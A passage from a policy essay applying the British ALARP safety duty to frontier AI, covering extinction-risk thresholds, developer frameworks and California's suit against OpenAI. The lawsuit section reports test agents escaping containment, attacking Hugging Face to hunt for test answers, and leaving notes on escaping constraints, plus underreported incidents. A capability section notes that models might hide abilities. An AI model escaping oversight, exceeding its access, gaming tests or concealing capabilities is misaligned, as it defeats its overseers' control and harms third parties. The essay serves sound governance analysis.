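Feakins and colleagues think ALARP helps even when the harm seems infinite, as with existential catastrophe, because the risk owner may still release the model once the cost of reducing the risk further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

The ALARP test applies to the improvement from a single measure, not to the whole risk, so a developer can refuse a measure that achieves nothing, however terrible the disaster. But if the harm is treated as infinite, it outweighs the cost of any measure that reduces its probability at all, and the developer would have to take every such measure, including not building the model. Even that conclusion is unstable, because the model might have helped to prevent another catastrophe, such as a pandemic. There would then be an infinite harm on each side, and comparing them could not settle whether to build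 the model.

Even a finite severity can make it hard for a developer to justify refusing a safeguard. About 8 billion people are alive, so at £2.5 million per death, extinction would count as a loss of £20,000 trillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer could refuse a safeguard costing £50 million a year only if the safeguard reduced the yearly chance of extinction by less than 1 in 4 billion.

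Now suppose that only withholding the model would remove the risk, and that this would again cost £20 billion a year. The developer must then withhold the model only if the yearly chance of extinction is above 1 in 10 million. But nobody can tell a model with a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone, which would fail the test, from one with a 1 in a billion chance, which would pass. For a harm this large, the test either requires the developer to give up the model or depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Feakins and colleagues' suggestion therefore fails in the case they offer it for, though ALARP can still help with smaller harms.

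In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) doubt more generally that cost-benefit analysis suits frontier AI, because the uncertainty is high and some of the harms are hard to measure. The value of preventing a fatality is also a poor guide to the value of preventing human extinction, partly because it is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves and so leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

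Relying on good practice, as HSE does for most hazards, would not let a regulator avoid the calculation. Good practice depends on an earlier comparison of risk and cost, which nobody can yet make for extinction.

### The British limits applied to the whole world

The published British limits do not settle what the maximum risk should be, because they give very different answers. If an event that kills everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk from it is also 1 in 10,000, which is exactly HSE's limit for a member of the public. That level of risk also means an average of 800,000 deaths a year.

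The alternative is to start from HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people, 1 in 5,000 a year, and tighten it in proportion to the number of deaths. For 8 billion deaths, the limit becomes 1 in 800 billion a year, which is 80 million times stricter than the first answer.

Some regulators are stricter still about large accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. The table applies each rule to an event that kills everyone.

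| Rule | Yearly chance allowed | Average deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's individual limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| HSE's 50-death limit, extended in proportion | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| Dutch nuclear rule, extended | 1 in 64 billion trillion | Almost none |

HSE did not intend either of its limits for this purpose. The individual limit protects people such as the neighbours of one large plant. If 3,000 neighbours each bear a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the plant would kill an average of 0.3 of them a year, and people elsewhere bear almost none of the risk.

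HSE doubted that the 50-death limit would suit even a burst dam, and human extinction would kill 8 billion people, 160 million times as many. Applying the limit to extinction also treats it as a very large number of separate deaths. After an industrial accident, survivors can look after the injured, compensate the families and change the rules, but extinction would leave nobody to do this.

Regulators disagree even about much smaller disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A government that wanted to copy an existing limit for AI would therefore have to explain why it chose that one.

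HSE's limit for the public of 1 in 10,000 a year is lenient, but it is still a useful check on what people say about AI. A 1% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit, yet someone who gives that estimate might call the risk low. To stay within the limit, the chance over ten years would have to be below about 0.1%.

Experts often give their risk estimates in words, as Anthropic did in its August Risk Report, and nobody can compare words with a numerical limit. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, also calls the likelihood of an extinction-level disaster from frontier research "very high" without giving a figure. The paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, but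 the three speak only for themselves.

### The argument over publishing numbers

Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the five said how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, and none had a process for estimating probabilities.

Collman and colleagues mainly object that developers list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those, rather than estimating the total risk. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. They reply that this would have been reasonable if Anthropic had shown that the risk was below a stated percentage, but that not understanding the danger was no reason to assume it was small.

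Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish an estimate of the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests might miss a dangerous ability, and how much remaining risk it would accept. They also want it to explain how it reached each figure. One objection is that critics would say the numbers were wrong. Collman and colleagues reply that inviting such criticism is largely why developers should publish them, because outsiders cannot correct an estimate they have not seen.

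They also predict that honest figures would show continued development to be reckless. Their review of five documents cannot prove this, but their case for publishing does not depend on it. Stelling and colleagues scored one developer at 4% for setting a risk tolerance, and observed that the company would operate with some tolerance whether or not it stated one. The newer documents from Anthropic and OpenAI still give no maximum probability.

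Koessler and colleagues at GovAI recommend that developers set risk thresholds, which state the greatest likelihood they will accept for a given severity of harm. A company that estimates the risk first and decides what is acceptable afterwards will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. A threshold set in advance makes that harder. If the company uses the same scale for biological weapons and cyberattacks, it is also less likely to spend heavily on the smaller danger and neglect the larger one. The company stays free to choose its safeguards, as under goal-setting law, so the government does not have to write today's methods into regulations.

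Koessler and colleagues take the objections seriously: there have been few incidents to learn from, people can use a general-purpose model in countless ways, not all of which are the developer's responsibility, and deciding how much risk is acceptable means making hard choices about the value of lives and of future generations. To the last objection, they reasonably reply that companies already make those choices, without saying so, whenever they release a model.

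A threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to divide the question among several groups of assessors, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much the model helps someone plan it, another how much it helps them obtain the pathogen, and a third how much it helps them release it.

Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would not let them decide a case alone. The developer would choose a maximum risk, map the ways a disaster could happen, work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that risk, and set its capability threshold at about that level. It would then rely mainly on capability tests, which are less uncertain than risk estimates.

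This would give capability thresholds a clearer basis, but it would not set a maximum risk. A developer whose risk estimate was too high could decide that the estimate was unreliable, or that the benefits were large enough, and leave its capability threshold unchanged. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now, though they think risk thresholds should count for more as estimates improve, and that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set them.

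Whoever sets a maximum also has to decide what it covers. American regulators used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. For AI, a limit on each model would let the total risk grow with every release. If ten companies each had ten models in use, an annual limit of 1 in a million per model would allow a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year.

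A limit on the risk that a model adds to existing dangers has a similar flaw. Each developer could argue that its own model added little to the risk from its competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk could then rise without anyone noticing. They also find no agreed method for combining different kinds of risk, or for deciding whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

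### Substitutes for a number

A government could define an intolerable band in words. According to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the three bands can apply to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". In 2001, for example, HSE said its inspectors would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. In some conditions, that reactor produces more heat as its cooling water turns to steam. The extra heat boils more water, and the reaction can run away. HSE objected to a property of the design, so the inspectors did not need to estimate how often such a reactor would explode.

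A regulator could similarly refuse any model that might cause a catastrophe and that its developer cannot reliably shut down. Rules like this are much more precise than a ban on "unacceptable" risk, but writing them requires experts to know which properties are dangerous. Engineers understood what was wrong with the Chernobyl design. AI researchers understand their models far less well, so the first rules would probably miss some dangers.

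HSE can also find a risk intolerable because it cannot allay public concern, even if experts consider the controls adequate. This is partly why regulations banned people under 18 from certain work with lead. A parliament could ban some kinds of AI on the same ground without estimating a probability. But HSE warned that regulating in response to a passing public mood can be very costly, so a government would need to find out whether the concern was likely to last.

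Another option is to ban named capabilities, such as the ability to design a new pathogen without human help. Evaluators can test for an ability more easily than estimate a risk. But Collman and colleagues point out that a capable model might hide what it can do, and they doubt that anyone could write a complete list of the capabilities to ban. Deep practical knowledge of biology might be enough to make an engineered pathogen possible, but so might a strong general ability to learn new skills, or to plan and delegate over a long period. Those general abilities also account for much of a model's usefulness, so a ban that covered every route would outlaw a great deal of harmless work.

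As HSE noted, a ban is also an incomplete solution once a hazard is widespread, which is why builders have to remove asbestos before they demolish a building. A ban on a dangerous model would be incomplete in the same way if the model's weights were already public.

A provisional ceiling could still rule out some models. A government could rule that, for now, no developer may go ahead if the yearly chance of its model killing everyone is above 1 in 10,000. No developer could prove that its model met this limit. But if a developer's own staff put the chance at 1 in 100, the developer would have to stop, and it could not defend itself by showing that further safeguards cost too much.

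A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be far more lenient than people ought to accept, since it allows an average of 800,000 deaths a year. It could still serve as a first ceiling, because very few people would defend a model that exceeded it. The government would have to say clearly that the ALARP duty still applied below the ceiling, or developers might treat the figure as a target, as reactor designers did with ONR's objectives. The government could also require a margin for error. If estimates might be wrong by a factor of 100, a developer would need an estimate below 1 in a million to argue that it was within the limit.

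The main danger of a ceiling is that developers would respond by keeping their risk estimates low or not writing them down. A ceiling would therefore need estimates from people who are not employed by the developer but can see its test results.

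## Who would set good practice for AI and enforce the duty

ONR's inspectors know enough engineering to dispute a nuclear operator's safety case, and they can refuse the operator permission to go ahead. Under the 1974 Act, inspectors can also enter a site, question the staff and copy documents. The operator had no part in writing much of the good practice that inspectors apply.

Without people like these, nobody checks the company's first judgement of what is reasonably practicable. An outside checker helps only if it examines the work properly, which QinetiQ did not do when it approved the work on the Nimrod's safety case.

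No British body can yet both set good practice for frontier AI and enforce the duty. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has experts who test frontier models, but it works by agreement with developers and was not set up as a regulator. HSE can stop dangerous work, but its research on AI has concentrated on ordinary workplaces. A regulator for frontier developers would need the institute's expertise and HSE's powers. It would also need a body of good practice, but little exists so far.

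### Where good practice would come from

Developers' own safety frameworks are the obvious place to start looking for good practice, because some name specific safeguards. Anthropic promises certain protections for any model that could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. They include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. An inspector could ask a rival that had a similar model without such screening to explain why.

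Anthropic's policy also recommends that, at each capability threshold, every developer in the industry should make a "strong argument" that its model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. ONR does something similar with safety cases.

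Trade associations are another source of good practice, since HSE sometimes recognises guidance that an industry has agreed. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has surveyed how its members set thresholds and is working on common methods for testing models and safeguards. It says that deciding how much risk is acceptable needs public discussion and "appropriate governance structures", and does not claim that its members should make that decision.

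Standards bodies involve more people. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends building on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Under its proposal, the next version would require companies to document decisions that trade safety against other aims, and the reasons for them. A company that did this would have most of the record an ALARP inspector needs.

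Government institutes could contribute evidence that developers have little reason to publish about themselves, such as how often a safeguard fails under attack. A regulator could use this evidence in an approved code of practice, which might need revising several times a year.

### Whether the standard would rise or fall

British regulators treat one company's better safeguard as evidence that others could adopt it, but they do not treat a widespread omission as evidence that a safeguard is impracticable. If that rule applied to AI, the best safeguard at any one company would tend to become the minimum for all of them. Stelling and colleagues scored most frameworks poorly, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

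American negligence law contains a similar rule. In 1932 a court held that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. Kierans and colleagues explain that the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost. They conclude that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States, because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

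A few rival developers could instead write the standard together and set it at a level they already meet. They know more about frontier models than anyone else, so a regulator without its own experts would probably accept their draft. A weak code can protect the companies that follow it, as the official noise code did in *Baker*.

The standard could also slip without anyone choosing to lower it. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep" when developers compare each new model only with what is already available. If every new release raised the risk by 5%, and each developer called that increase negligible, the risk after 20 releases would be about 2.7 times what it was at the start.

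The evidence suggests that standards of good practice would fall without a regulator. Anthropic had the highest score in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, and it has since made its most demanding commitments depend on what others do. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI would need that monitoring anyway after its agents had broken into another company, so the request would add little to what it had to do. It does suggest that developers will accept a higher standard if their rivals have to meet it too. The nuclear ratchet worked because inspectors, not the companies, decided which practices the next company had to match.

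### What the frameworks say about competitors

Several developers state in their frameworks that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. The table is based on the Forum's survey, except for the Anthropic entry, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Developer | How competitors affect its safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if another company has released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards |
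| Google | May make its adoption of the protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic | Will follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations only if confident that other relevant developers are doing so |
| Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | Judge a model by what it adds to tools that are already available |

OpenAI's conditions require it to rigorously confirm that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. If OpenAI and one careful rival both followed this rule, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's. But a third company with almost no safeguards could lead both to lower theirs to just above its level.

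Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an employee in a personal capacity, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if others did not make them. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

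Anthropic reasons that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

### "A rival would do it anyway"

This argument would mostly fail under the ALARP duty, because section 3 of the 1974 Act concerns how an employer runs its own business. If two chemical works stand beside the same town and one has no gas detector, the other cannot use that as a reason to omit its own, since the town would then face two unprotected works. A developer could, however, count as a cost any customers it would permanently lose by waiting for a safeguard.

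A developer could argue more narrowly that a safeguard achieves little because criminals will switch to a competitor's model. This is harder to dismiss because the gross disproportion test requires measuring how much harm the safeguard prevents. When a measure moves danger from neighbours to workers, HSE already subtracts that danger from the measure's benefit. A court might be less willing to subtract crimes that someone commits with another company's product, but the point is arguable.

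Even if a court accepted the switching argument, it would excuse the developer only if almost all the harm would happen anyway through a rival's model. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million a year and prevents £200 million worth of harm. At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £2 billion. If 80% of the harm would happen anyway, the benefit falls to £40 million and the limit to £400 million, so the developer must still adopt the safeguard. It could refuse only if more than 97.5% of the harm would happen anyway.

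Two developers might both be able to show that, and each could then refuse a safeguard that would work well if both adopted it. A regulator could require every developer in its jurisdiction to adopt the safeguard by the same deadline, as the government did with TPWS.

Foreign developers complicate enforcement. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, incomplete enforcement could put responsible companies at a disadvantage in a global race. This gives governments a serious reason to seek agreements with each other. Letting each company decide for itself would be a poor response, because any developer can call itself responsible. If a country wants to accept more risk to stay ahead of foreign rivals, ministers should make that decision openly and answer for it.

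### Whether the benefits of AI count

Anthropic weighs a model's overall risks against its overall benefits, but under the British test only the sacrifice involved in a particular precaution counts against taking it. A developer could not cite its model's usefulness for writing software as a reason not to screen for dangerous biology, since the screening would not affect that use. It could cite harmless medical research that the screening blocked by mistake, if a court treated that loss as part of the sacrifice.

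The case for counting safety benefits is stronger. Suppose a model can find security flaws in hospital computers, and delaying its release by three months would leave those flaws unrepaired for that much longer. The developer could subtract that danger from the safety gained by waiting. But it would need to show that hospitals would use the model to make repairs, and that giving a few security teams early access would not achieve the same thing.

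British law may become more lenient towards companies. The nuclear taskforce wanted to let companies consider whether a precaution would prevent "a desirable activity", and the government plans to let ONR consider economic growth. Almost every frontier developer believes its work is desirable and good for growth. If these considerations applied to AI without clear limits, developers could use them to justify omitting nearly any expensive safeguard.

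### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may provide an early test of which safeguards are reasonable. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, about 700 agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

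California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

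OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also promised to keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

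Arguing that every laboratory has the problem is a weak defence under both the British approach and the tugboat case, because a whole industry can be careless. The defence would be better if OpenAI could show that other developers had used stronger containment and still failed. Under *Baker*, a company can also rely on the knowledge and standards of its time.

After the attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. Since it could start on these measures within weeks, they were probably practicable in July. But Asquith's comparison has to be made before the accident, so California also needs to show what OpenAI knew beforehand. A group of state attorneys general had already argued in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was on notice. The most damaging evidence against OpenAI,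 if accurate, comes from reports cited in the letter that an agent had left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that earlier tests had involved disconnected monitoring systems.

California also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards during testing. OpenAI has a good reason to do so, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. Lord Atkin accepted a similar reason in *Coltness Iron v Sharp*, but the machine in that case was unguarded for only a few minutes. OpenAI's agents attacked for days, and OpenAI could have used better isolation and monitoring instead.

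The cost of monitoring would be fairly easy to judge. At the 20% overhead of OpenAI's new system, a test that needs £1 million of computing would cost £200,000 more. At £2.5 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to pay if monitoring prevented an average of at least 0.008 deaths per test. Removing a 1 in 125,000 chance of killing 1,000 people would meet that threshold. California fears that stray agents could disrupt hospitals and power grids, so a chance of that size is not fanciful, though nobody has measured it.

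The court may never rule on which safeguards were reasonable. California is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and much of its case is that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. A judge could decide whether it did without ruling on the safeguards themselves, or the parties could settle.

### If OpenAI had to prove its case

California generally has to prove its allegations, and it says OpenAI has made that difficult. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

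A rule like section 40 of the 1974 Act would make withholding information a poor strategy. Once the state proved a material risk, OpenAI would need to say which forms of isolation it had considered, what they would have cost and why it had rejected them. The National Coal Board lost *Edwards* because it had no such evidence. A developer that expected this rule to apply would have good reason to record its decisions before each test.

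A British prosecution would still be difficult, because the 1974 Act protects health and safety, and stolen datasets injure nobody. The prosecution would have to rely on the danger that the agents might have attacked a hospital or something similar, and without an injury it would have to identify what OpenAI did wrong. Reversing the burden of proof therefore helps a competent regulator much more than a weak one, since someone still has to know enough to reject a plausible but wrong explanation of why better isolation was impossible.

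The reversal is also one reason nuclear companies buy safeguards they do not need, and it might lead AI developers to commission long reports to protect themselves in court. A regulator could reduce this by asking developers for a few pages listing the measures they rejected and the price of each.

### Liability, audits and licences

A public interest law nonprofit has also sued to hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face intrusion (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). At least eight states have sued the company over harm they say ChatGPT does to children and adults (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Lawsuits like these can force a company to reveal evidence, and they do not require a legislature to write technical rules first.

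The penalties may be too small to change much. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. The state could count violations differently, and it also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which would hurt the company more.

For a catastrophe, by contrast, the threat of damages would deter a developer too little. A disaster that killed a million people would cost £2.5 trillion at the British value of preventing a death, probably more than any developer could pay. American nuclear law caps operators' liability at the insurance available, which speeds up compensation but, as Kierans and colleagues point out, does nothing to limit the harm. They prefer another feature of nuclear law, which keeps an operator with inadequate security liable when a third party causes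 the damage. Applied to AI, that rule would weaken a developer's defence that a terrorist was to blame.

Audits can find problems before anyone is hurt, and Illinois will require them every year from 2028, but auditors need a standard to apply. If the developer has promised only to keep risk "acceptable", they can check little beyond whether the right people signed the right documents, which is what went wrong with military safety cases. An ALARP duty would let auditors check more than that. For example, they could pick ten safeguards that the developer had rejected and check whether its reasons were sound. A yearly audit may come months after a dangerous test, so audits would work best if someone also had the power to intervene sooner.

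Licensing provides that power, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, argues that the United States already has something like a licensing system. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary scheme to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

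Lawfare's description is fair as far as power goes, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its best models for weeks will not treat a request as optional. But the arrangement is a poor way to enforce a duty of reasonable safety. A British company that ONR refuses can compare the decision with published principles, but in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Neither a developer nor its competitors can learn what is reasonably practicable from a decision without reasons.

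Access before release would also have come too late for Hugging Face, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI learned of the escape from Hugging Face in July. An AI regulator could put a hold point, like those in a nuclear project, before any test in which a developer removes a dangerous model's safeguards. The regulator could then ask how the developer would find out if an agent escaped.
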